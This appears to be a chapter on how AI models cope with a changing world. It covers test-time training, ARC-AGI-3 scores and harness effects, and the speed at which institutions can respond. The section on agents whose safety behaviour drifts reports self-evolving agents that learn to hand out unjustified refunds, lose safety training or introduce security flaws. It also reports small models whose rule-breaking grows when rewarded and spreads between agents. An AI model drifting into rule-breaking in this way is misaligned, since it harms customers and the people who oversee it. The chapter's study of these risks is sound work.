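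A model that has seen a paper can fill in its missing words more easily, so part of the decline in such tests probably comes from not having seen the text rather than from a loss of skill. The steady scores on the other questions suggest that models can apply what they know to new papers. But questions written by a language model may be easier or more uniform, and new scientific papers usually rely on familiar concepts and methods.

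A model with a much earlier cutoff would face conditions that differ more from its training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1913, and a set of 2,344 historical events built to test both the model's competence and whether its knowledge stops at the cutoff. Researchers can use such models to test responses to a century of real change, with little risk that the answers were in the training data.

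If language changes steadily, developers might be able to prepare a model for future data by continuing the recent trend in its weights. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) tested this in *Temporal Generalization*, using models trained on successive periods, and also tried averaging the weights of past models. On news, academic papers, satellite images and yearbook photographs, no method consistently beat using the latest model. Sometimes the best projection moved the weights backward, against the recent trend. The models had at most 770 million parameters, but the difficulty applies at any size, because without assumptions about how the world changes, the future can differ from the past in any way.

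Developers can at least measure how a model's performance changes over time. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5.6, a recent OpenAI model, on questions sorted by date. On later questions, its scores were lower in a task about scientific citations and higher in a task about the news. The news questions covered 2007 to 2020, all before the model's training, so performance can differ greatly even across past years, which a single average score would not show.

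Among 19 open models tested on 12 dated sets of questions, a model's score on the latest year predicted its score on the following year with about a third less error than its average over all earlier years did. The latest score was the better predictor because most of the changes were gradual. After an abrupt change, it could be as misleading as the average.

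## AI models that adapt while in use

A developer whose model is going out of date can retrain it, but the world may change again before the new version is ready. A model that adapts while in use can respond sooner, much as an animal that learns doesn't have to wait for its species to evolve. It can adapt through in-context learning, using information in its input to adjust to a task without changing its weights, or through test-time training, which updates its weights on the data it receives in use.

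### Inferring the task from examples

If a user gives a language model a few film reviews, each followed by a label, the model will usually label the next review in the same way. One way to understand this is as Bayesian updating. The tasks that were common in pretraining act like prior beliefs, and the examples in the input are evidence about which task the model faces now. For each task *k*,

P(*k* | examples) ∝ P(*k*) × P(examples | *k*).

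Suppose a model can represent two labeling tasks. The usual task has a prior probability of 90% and uses "1" for favorable reviews and "0" for unfavorable ones. The other has a prior probability of 10% and reverses the labels. If one label in ten is a typing error, an example that fits the reversed labels is nine times as likely under the reversed task as under the usual one. After one such example, the two tasks are equally probable. After two, the reversed task has a probability of 90%, and after three, about 99%.

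Now suppose the labels really mark whether a review names an actor, and the model gives this task a prior of zero because it can't represent it. Zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero, so no number of examples will lead the model to infer the task. About half the examples will fit the usual labels and half the reversed ones, so the model will shift back and forth between these two wrong answers. If the task were merely rare, with a prior of one in a million, a few dozen examples would usually be enough to make it the most probable.

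Real models only approximate this calculation. They can also combine familiar elements into tasks that never appeared in training, so it is hard to know which tasks have zero weight. But the example is consistent with Ma and colleagues' proven guarantee, which no longer holds for tasks absent from pretraining. It also shows that in-context learning is temporary, because the model returns to its prior once the examples leave its input.

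### Updating the weights

Tent, a method from 2021, adapts an image classifier without any correct answers. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models*, describe it as minimizing entropy by adjusting the network's normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing through it. Entropy measures how unsure a prediction is:

*H* = −Σ *p* × log₂ *p*,

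where the sum runs over the possible answers. A classifier that gives 70% to "cat" and 30% to "dog" has an entropy of 0.88 bits. At 90% and 10% the entropy is 0.47, and at complete certainty it is zero. Tent has the classifier label a batch of new pictures, calculates the average entropy, changes the layers' scaling slightly in the direction that lowers it, and moves on to the next batch.

A classifier trained on clear photographs might start to receive foggy ones. Fog reduces contrast, which weakens the signals inside the network and makes the classifier less confident. Scaling the signals up raises its confidence on most pictures at once. If its outputs already tended toward the right answer for most of them, its accuracy can improve too.

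However, the method cannot check whether those leanings are correct. If the only possible answers are "cat" and "dog," and *p* is the probability the classifier gives to "cat," then *z* = ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] is positive when it leans toward "cat" and negative when it leans toward "dog." For a single picture, lowering the entropy changes *z* in proportion to *z* × *p* × (1 − *p*), which has the same sign as *z*. Each picture therefore pushes the classifier further in the direction it already leans. Only the scaling that all the pictures share can turn a wrong answer into a right one.

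Training on a task's own demonstrations is safer because they include correct answers. The best-known results come from ARC-AGI-1, a set of 1,000 puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet released in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids that follow an unstated rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. In a typical version of test-time training, a program hides one pair, trains the model to predict it from the others, and repeats this for each pair. Rotating and reflecting the grids creates more exercises, so three pairs in eight orientations give 24. The program then runs the model on the new grid and restores the original weights before the next puzzle.

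The winner of the first ARC-AGI contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of handwritten rules. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, report that the best open-source entry of 2024 reached 53.5% through test-time training. That was a breakthrough then, but ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. Smaller systems have improved too. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winner of this year's ARC-AGI-2 contest scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% for last year's winner.

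### Test-time training under distribution shift

Kuwataka and Suzuki (2025), in *Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions*, compared the two kinds of adaptation directly. They trained a small two-layer language model to predict a number from eight inputs. In every task, the answer came from a weighted sum of the inputs passed through a curve. The weights and part of the curve differed from task to task. They then gave the model some worked examples from a new task and tested how well it predicted the next answer, either from the examples alone or after also training it on them.

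When the new tasks were of the same kind as those in pretraining, test-time training made no difference. The researchers then varied the curve's cubic term, which had been constant throughout pretraining, between 0.5 and 1.5 times its original size. Test-time training now did significantly better, and its accuracy kept improving with more examples. A Bayesian interpretation could be that the model had learned to treat the cubic term as fixed and so gave other sizes almost no prior probability. Updating the model's weights allowed it to drop that assumption.

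Kuwataka and Suzuki also proved a limit on the error of a one-layer model that uses test-time training. As the number of examples and the width of the network grow, the error approaches the noise in the data. One part of the limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so quadrupling the examples halves it. Their theory also implied that in-context learning would do poorly on curves that vary between tasks, but in the experiment it did surprisingly well as long as the curves varied in the same way as in pretraining.

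This is good evidence that updating a model's weights can overcome an assumption that in-context learning cannot. But the test used a tiny model and artificial data, and the model received correct answers from the new conditions, which are often unavailable just after a change.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, built ARC-AGI-3 to test how well AI systems adapt to something new. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 game environments, 25 of them public demonstrations and 110 private. Each game is a series of levels on a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo the last move. The screen changes only after a move. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win.

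The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so players need only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. They also tried to make every game different, and considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both with half the code of two separate solutions. The private games are harder than the public ones, and most of their mechanics don't appear in the public set.

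To set a human baseline, the foundation paid nearly 500 members of the public to play at a test center in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, once each, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. This is the basis for its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, and in only 145 of them (42%) did the player finish the whole game. All ten players finished one game, but only two of 14 finished another.

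The score depends on how many moves a player needs. The baseline for a level, *h*, is the median number of moves among the people who completed it. An AI that completes the level in *a* moves scores

(*h* / *a*)²,

with a small bonus for beating the baseline. Twice as many moves as the baseline earn 25%, and ten times as many would earn 1%, although the testers stop a model after five times as many. Later levels count for more, with the second level weighing twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. The overall score is the average over all the games and can't exceed 100%.

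Each level's baseline excludes people who failed the level, so it is a higher standard than average human play. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

The table shows how fast the best scores rose on the 55 private games that the foundation uses to test commercial models, with its standard test software.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.4% |
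| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

If each game had six levels, a model that matched the human baseline on the first level of every game and then got stuck would score about 5%. The models of March 2026 scored below 1%, so they were failing even at the introductory levels.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a score of 99.9% with different software, which preserved Astra's reasoning between moves. Another run with that software scored 98.6%, and in that run Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI systems even after the systems learned to finish the games.

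### How earlier models misread the games

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded games by two models that scored below 1%. Most often, a model noticed what a key did but never worked out what it was for. In one game, the player must turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a pattern. Within six moves, Opus 4.7 had seen that one key turned the bucket and another dipped it, but never combined the two into a plan.

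The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply. Gregory Kamradt, the foundation's president, makes the same point in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* and adds that the models of the time had been trained heavily for coding. Mistaking one game for another resembles an evolutionary trap, because a visual cue that had identified a familiar game in the training data now led the models to the wrong moves.

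Even winning a level could mislead a model. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 moves while believing that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough that acting on this false belief still worked. The second level required the player to push shapes into matching places, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. Winning the first level had strengthened its false belief, much as Kasper's success with contact aligners misled its engineers.

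The two models also failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 quickly settled on a theory and kept it when it was wrong, while GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities, often including the right one, but didn't commit to it. Adapting to a new game requires both considering alternatives and committing to the right one, and a score near zero doesn't show which ability is missing.

### How much depended on memory

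Some of the failures came from the test software, or harness, which determines what information a model receives and retains. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so the model had access to at most about the last 40 screens.

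OpenAI's engineers kept the model's reasoning and summarized earlier play instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text because it no longer had to work out the game again at each move.

OpenAI had an interest in this result, but the foundation later found a similar effect in its own tests of Astra. The foundation's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The alternative, a provider adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses long records. The foundation tested both at six levels of reasoning effort.

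| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, Astra did almost equally well at every setting. It could evidently work out the games, but under the standard harness it seems to have lost much of what it had worked out. Oddly, under the standard harness it scored lower with a little reasoning than with none. Without private reasoning, Astra may have put more of its thinking into its notes, but the results don't establish this.

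The adapter runs also cost less, about $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the standard runs. Across all settings, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens on games that both harnesses solved.

Adaptation without weight changes therefore depends on the whole system around a model. In the Bayesian example, a model that loses its conclusions has to infer the task again from the evidence, and a model that loses the evidence too falls back toward its prior. A person playing these games remembers earlier thoughts without any special software, so the adapter may allow a fairer comparison with people. The standard harness tests whether a model writes down what it will need later, which also matters.

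Chollet told The Decoder that general settings available to every customer are fair, while harnesses built for the benchmark are not. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

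More elaborate harnesses can raise scores further. In *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026), models write a Python simulation of each game and test plans in it before making a move. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 both scored 100% this way on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. With an older model, Opus 4.8, the researchers also tried repairing the simulation automatically whenever it made a wrong prediction. This made the simulations much more accurate, but an accurate simulation doesn't by itself reveal the game's goal, and the model scored 83%, compared with 88% when it decided for itself when to ask for repairs.

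### Whether practice on similar games explains the gain

Training data may well have helped, because the foundation thinks it did on the earlier puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the prompt contained only grids of numbers, yet the model's reasoning used the correct color for each number. This suggests that the model had seen many such puzzles in training. A developer can have a model invent puzzles of this kind, solve them, check the solutions and train on the correct ones, millions of times over. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) therefore concluded that the reasoning of leading models was still limited by the knowledge their training covered.

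ARC-AGI-3's designers tried to prevent this by keeping most of the games private and making them unlike the public ones. An early experiment suggests that narrow preparation doesn't carry over to different games. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while working with three of the public games, and the foundation then tried it on others. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0% in another game. If practice explains Astra's results, the practice games must have been much more varied than those three.

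Practice also can't explain why Astra's results differed between its two harnesses, since the weights were the same in both. Astra's notes look more like analysis than recall. It recorded the positions of objects, the length of moving parts and the order of planned moves in a shorthand it invented during the game. According to The Decoder, the foundation likewise attributed Opus 5's earlier jump to 30.2% to stronger logical reasoning.

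Some of the gain could still come from training on similar games rather than from adaptation during use. The foundation excludes systems that it knows were specially prepared, but it can't inspect the training data of commercial models. Only OpenAI could settle this, by retraining Astra without similar games. Even so, memorized solutions are unlikely to explain success on so many private games.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, explain why testers can't tell how a system adapted even when it wins efficiently. One system may find out why its first idea failed and change the faulty part, while another tries new ideas until one works. They propose changing the evidence or the task in a controlled way and checking whether the system's behavior changes to match. In a game, for example, testers could swap what two keys do halfway through. A system that had learned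 the rules should revise only its beliefs about those keys.

### What the games leave out

The foundation says Astra's results are not proof of artificial general intelligence. It describes the games as tightly bounded, with deterministic mechanics and fixed, closed-ended goals. The same move in the same situation always has the same effect, so one careful experiment can settle a question. In a business or a hospital, the same action can succeed one day and fail the next, and people may disagree about what counts as success. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, calls Astra impressive but considers it unknown how robustly it can model new situations.

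The games also give frequent feedback. The screen changes after every move, and finishing a level confirms that something worked. By contrast, a model that approves loans might not learn about defaults until two years later. If it approves 100 loans a day, 250 days a year, it will have approved 50,000 before the first results arrive. If the economy has changed by then, those results will reflect conditions that no longer exist.

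Mistakes in the games also have minor consequences. Many can be undone with one move, and human testers could restart a level. A player that ruins its first attempt and then solves the level quickly can still score well. When a decision can't be retried, only the first attempt counts, and the experiments that make adaptation possible may be too dangerous to run.

### When adaptation makes a model worse

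Tent's weakness becomes serious when conditions change so much that most of a model's tentative predictions are wrong. Tent then adjusts the shared scaling in the wrong direction, which makes the model more confident in its errors.

Language models that learn from their own answers face a similar danger. Zheng and colleagues warn that such a model can reinforce its own hallucinations, and that a model judging its own work tends to confirm it. Their method stores written rules instead of changing the model's weights. On questions with a single right answer, it compares several attempts, treats the most common answer as correct, and learns nothing if every answer is different.

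Voting helps only when the model is usually right. Suppose a model makes five independent attempts at a question with two plausible answers. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 68% of the time. If that chance drops to 40%, the majority is wrong 68% of the time, and the model stores a rule based on the error. The model is most likely to be wrong this often in new conditions.

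Weight updates can also erase old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A classifier that has adapted to fog may do worse when the fog lifts. EATA, a successor to Tent, reduces this by penalizing changes to the weights. To limit forgetting, Kuwataka and Suzuki begin test-time training by having the model imitate the original model's output. The ARC-AGI-1 systems that restored their weights after each puzzle avoided forgetting altogether, but they couldn't carry anything they learned to the next puzzle.

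### Agents whose safety behavior drifts

An agent that keeps what it learns can gradually lose safe habits as well as skills. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao et al., 2025) studied agents that changed their own weights, memories, tools or ways of organizing work. It found harmful changes of all four kinds, even in agents built on leading models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Safety training became less effective as agents accumulated memories of past tasks, and agents that made or reused tools sometimes introduced security flaws. In one example, a customer service agent learns from experience to give refunds too readily.

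This drift is a form of selection. If an agent keeps the strategies that earned high ratings, and customers rate refunds highly, the strategy of giving refunds will spread through its memory whether or not the refunds are justified. The rating is the wrong measure, like sweetness in the fruit grower's case, so an agent that learns better from ratings will give more unjustified refunds.

*Alignment Tipping Process*, a paper published soon afterward, tested how two models with about 8 billion parameters each behaved when breaking a rule was rewarded. As the models experienced these rewards, their initial good behavior eroded quickly. In groups, agents also copied one another's successful violations. These were small models in settings designed to reward misconduct, so the results show that such drift can happen but are weak evidence of how often it does in ordinary use.

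Drift also limits what safety tests before release can establish, because every stored memory, new tool or weight update can change how the agent behaves. Developers can repeat the tests after each important change and keep an earlier version to restore. This works best when changes are infrequent and the tests include the conditions the agent now faces.

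## Institutions built for human speed and agents that act faster

A developer can restore an earlier version of an agent that has drifted, but only after someone notices the problem and decides what to do. Regulators, companies and scientific conferences have the same limitation. Their procedures lasted because they worked well enough for actions taken by people, who are slow, get tired and usually leave traces of who they are. These procedures can fail when software performs the same actions thousands of times faster.

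### How much happens before a correction

An institution's response to harmful behavior has four steps. Detection is noticing the behavior, and deliberation is deciding what to do about it. Action is giving the order, such as an instruction to stop. Correction is the time until the order has taken effect everywhere. If an agent acts at a rate *r*, the number of harmful actions before it stops is

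*N* = *r* × (detection time + deliberation time + action time + correction time).

If an AI customer service agent makes one unjustified refund a second and the company takes 72 hours to respond, the agent will have made 259,200 bad refunds. A clerk who made five an hour, eight hours a day, would have made 120 in those three days. To limit the agent to 120, the company would have to respond within two minutes.

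The table divides the 72 hours into invented times for each step, and shows the effect of two improvements.

| Step | Ordinary response | With an automatic alarm | With an alarm and an automatic stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 48 hours | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Deliberation | 20 hours | 20 hours | None |
| Action | 3 hours | 3 hours | 1 minute |
| Correction | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Bad refunds | 259,200 | 86,460 | 3,720 |

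The alarm detects the problem almost immediately, but the agent still makes 72,000 bad refunds during the 20 hours managers spend deliberating. The automatic stop does much better because the managers agreed in advance when to use it, so they can work out what went wrong after the agent has stopped.

The formula counts every action equally, no matter how bad it is. A company can reverse a refund, but it can't recall a secret that an agent has emailed to a stranger. Running a thousand copies of the agent multiplies *r* by a thousand.

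Most institutions depend on actions taking long enough that a warning can arrive before much damage is done. They rely on effort to limit volume, since few people will write fifty complaints or fifty research papers in a month. They also depend on investigators being able to find a responsible person to question or punish. These conditions can fail separately. A trading program with a known owner can act too fast for anyone to intervene, while a flood of papers may arrive over months, each with a named author.

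### The crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate American markets, published a joint report on the "flash crash" that autumn. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes that report at length and adds its own analysis of the trading records.

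At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* lists slower methods the company could have chosen, such as managing the sale personally. The company instead used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes, while the joint report says the same firm had once taken more than five hours to complete a sale of this size.

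The program used trading volume as a cue for how fast to sell. Heavy trading usually means many people are willing to buy, so a large seller can sell faster without pushing the price down much. On May 6, much of the trading came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding many contracts for long. They bought from the fund and soon resold, often to one another, so volume was high even though few lasting buyers had appeared. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

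*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) describes the resulting loop, in which selling raised the volume and higher volume made the program sell faster. A simple model shows when such a loop gets out of hand. Let *B* be the volume per minute that has nothing to do with the program, and suppose each contract the program sells leads to *m* contracts of trading in total, including its own sale. The program's sales settle at

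0.09*B* / (1 − 0.09*m*) per minute.

If *B* is 10,000 and nobody resells, *m* is 1 and the program sells 989 contracts a minute. It sells 1,636 if *m* is 5 and 9,000 if *m* is 10. If *m* exceeds about 11, its sales keep growing until something else stops them.

The other traders could not absorb so much selling. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined holdings of all the short-term intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of the fund's order, and that the high-frequency traders responded to price changes the same way during the crash as on the previous three days. Their programs were following rules that worked when buyers and sellers roughly balanced, so their behavior is a good example of mismatch, not a malfunction.

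By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, under 1% of the number that morning. Duffy (2010), then executive chairman of the company that owns the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, told the Senate that the price had just dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, on sales of 1,100 contracts. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, during which traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. When trading resumed, prices stabilized, and by 3:08 they were nearly back to where they had started.

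Five seconds is too short for people to discuss anything. The pause worked because the exchange had decided in advance how large a fall should trigger it. But it protected only one market. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, and the exchanges later canceled those trades.

Researchers still dispute how much of the crash the fund caused. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader working from a house near London, with placing orders on the day of the crash that he intended to cancel. The CFTC alleged that these orders had contributed to the crash. In 2016, he pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing deceptive orders. The exchange had paused trading within seconds of the worst fall, but the authorities took almost five years to charge anyone.

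### How circuit breakers have performed

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically pauses trading after a large price change. The US already had one for the whole stock market, but the fall on May 6 was too small to trigger it. Within weeks, the SEC was considering a rule for individual shares. If a share in the S&P 500 moved more than 10% in five minutes, trading in it would stop for five minutes so that more buyers and sellers could appear.

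The new rule took effect that June, and its first halt, in shares of the Washington Post Company, resulted from mistaken trades. The rule acted only after a bad trade had happened, so one error could stop an otherwise healthy market. Starting in 2013, regulators replaced it with Limit Up–Limit Down, which blocks trades too far from a share's average price over the previous five minutes, so nobody has to cancel them afterwards. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses.

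The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* counted 1,278 halts under this system that day, in 471 shares and funds. Many of the halts were in funds that hold a basket of shares, and traders had trouble valuing a fund when some of its shares weren't trading. Each pause made sense for the security it covered, but hundreds of pauses at once removed information that other traders needed.

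Regulators had also made the breaker for the whole market more sensitive. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the S&P 500 fell by 7% on four days, and each time trading stopped for 15 minutes. A working group of exchanges and financial firms later concluded that the halts had worked as intended. On three of the four days, the index still closed below the level that had triggered the halt. A breaker is supposed to give people time to think, and the bad news was real, so these further losses don't mean the halts failed. But nobody knows how those days would have gone without them.

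Circuit breakers can also make a fall worse. In January 2016, China introduced one that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market twice in its first four days, and regulators then suspended it. The two thresholds were so close that investors probably hurried to sell before the market shut.

Circuit breakers in American stock markets have worked fairly well under favorable conditions. A halt applies everywhere a share trades, on or off an exchange. Prices show trouble immediately, and a short pause in trading does little harm. An AI agent that sends emails, writes code and buys services may use many separate systems, and no comparable rule covers all of them. Stopping an agent that helps run a hospital may itself be dangerous.

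### When effort no longer limits volume

Theoretical computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, where committees of researchers select the papers. One of the most important conferences, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), had been receiving about 800 submissions. In November 2026, its public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, contained 1,665.

Reviewers with enough time to spend six hours on each of 800 papers would have less than three hours for each of 1,665. Each paper may also need more attention than before. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee argues that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. A long, careful proof used to be a reliable cue that its author understood the subject, because such proofs were hard to produce. Reviewers who still rely on that cue can fall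 into something like an evolutionary trap.

The committee responded with experimental rules. Each author may submit at most five papers, all submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and an author must explain each paper in a video. Being named publicly gives authors a reason not to submit weak work, and the video restores some of the effort. The video may also show whether the author understands the paper, though the author could read out an AI-written explanation. The five-paper limit doesn't cap the total number of submissions, which doubled despite the new rules. The increase could also have causes other than AI, such as more people entering the field.

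Machine learning conferences have the same problem. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues describe concern about people who submit many small variations on one idea, which they think generative AI makes worse. ICLR 2027, another large conference, allows 20 papers per author, but only one from anyone who has never published at a major conference in the field. This limit should deter newcomers from using AI to submit many weak papers, but it also prevents a talented newcomer from submitting two good ones.

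Volume would be a problem even if all the papers were good. Feige (2026) reports in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that work done almost entirely by AI, and comparable to papers at major conferences, is becoming more frequent. A committee that can recognize poor papers can reject them quickly, but it couldn't do the same with a thousand good ones and would have to reconsider what the conference is for.

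Volunteers who maintain software face a similar flood. Between July 1 and mid-October 2026, the security team for the programming language PHP published 15 confirmed flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and contractors, one of whom reads each report before reaching a verdict. That rule is sensible when a skilled person needs several days to write a report, but if AI can write one in minutes, reports can arrive faster than people can read them.

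### The PHP flaws of October 2026

By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use PHP. On October 21, 2026, its developers released emergency patches for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run commands on a website's server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of the delays.

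A developer found the first signs of one flaw in 2024. The security team worked out several possible fixes, but each could break existing software or create a new weakness. The team decided by consensus, and nobody had yet shown how an attacker could use the flaw, so the work stalled and restarted over months. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure," and the team is moving toward majority decisions.

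In *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, Krazit (2026) describes an OpenAI program that gave open-source projects access to otherwise restricted cybersecurity models. Through this program, the security firm Calif began auditing PHP in late July. On August 11, one of its researchers reported a way to take over servers, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. Since two groups had found it at the same time, attackers with similar tools might soon have found it too. The developers made the fix their top priority, but it still took 71 days. AI helped them group and check reports, while people made every decision and worked on every patch.

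To keep attackers from using the flaws first, everyone involved had to stay silent until the patches were ready. Two days before the planned release, the flaws' identification numbers began to circulate online. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, recounts that Calif then accidentally published a video of its attack and another company, Chainguard, released software containing the fix before the agreed time. Attackers could study that software to identify the flaw. The developers brought the release forward by a day.

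A patch protects a server only once somebody installs it. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators who spent the day finding out whether they used PHP and where to get the new version. Hundreds of sites went offline as a precaution, in effect a manual circuit breaker. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never be patched.

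Attackers moved quickly. Amazon found attempts to exploit the PHP bug dating from October 17, four days before the patches (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*). By October 22, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, though German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had yet worked (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*). By October 26, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had made easy to break into, but no one had reported mass exploitation (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*).

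Reports were absent partly because detection was delayed. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, describes a claim by the security firm Dream that an attacker had compromised 24 firewalls, mostly on October 23 and 24. The news came out on October 29. The attacker had narrowed about 19,000 firewalls to 240 targets and tailored the attack to them, and Dream found signs that AI tools had helped. If Dream is right, a serious but narrow campaign was already under way while public reports were still reassuring.

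Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the response was an overreaction. This is hard to judge because patching and disconnecting servers left attackers with fewer targets. Decoy servers help answer the question because their owners leave them vulnerable on purpose. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counted 209,276 attempts on the firm's decoys by October 28 and only two confirmed successes, both from one address. Some attempts may have hit decoys that weren't vulnerable, but the low success rate suggests that the flaws were hard to exploit.

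So the difficulty of the attack probably did more to prevent a disaster than the speed of the response. That difficulty may not last, since the security firm Trail of Bits built an attack that its chief executive says works on ordinary servers, though the firm chose not to release it. Low success rates also protect less against automated attackers. At two successes in 209,276 attempts, a program that tried once a second would succeed about every 29 hours, if it had enough targets and its success rate were no lower.

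### Deadlines for reporting incidents

New York and California have set deadlines for AI developers to report serious safety incidents. New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives large developers 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An agent acting once a second would take 259,200 actions in 72 hours and 1,296,000 in 15 days.

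These figures overstate the difference between the laws if the developer acts responsibly. It can stop its agent at once and write the report afterwards, and the extra days may make the report more accurate. The deadline matters more when the danger has spread beyond the developer's control, or when other companies use similar models and need a warning.

Reporting is also only a small part of a response. Both deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so they don't speed up detection. Once officials have the report, they still have to understand it, decide what to do and make sure somebody does it. If a state received every report within an hour but took a month to decide what to do, its response would still take about a month.

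### Identity, liability and automatic enforcement

Several proposals from 2025 would make it easier to find the person behind an agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues) proposes that agents carry digital credentials showing who authorized them and what they may do. A bank could then refuse a payment from an agent whose user had only allowed it to compare prices. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues) also proposes agent identities, plus shared systems for reporting incidents and undoing harmful actions.

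Credentials work best where people have a reason to demand them, as banks do. An attacker trying to break into a server will not present one. Server operators could block every agent without a credential, but they would first have to tell agents from people, and a stolen credential would point investigators to the wrong person.

Identity matters for liability because a court needs someone to hold responsible. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) compares AI agents with human agents, such as brokers, who act on someone else's behalf. The law usually controls human agents through incentives, monitoring and penalties. Kolt argues that these methods may work poorly for AI agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret, and calls for new rules on visibility and liability.

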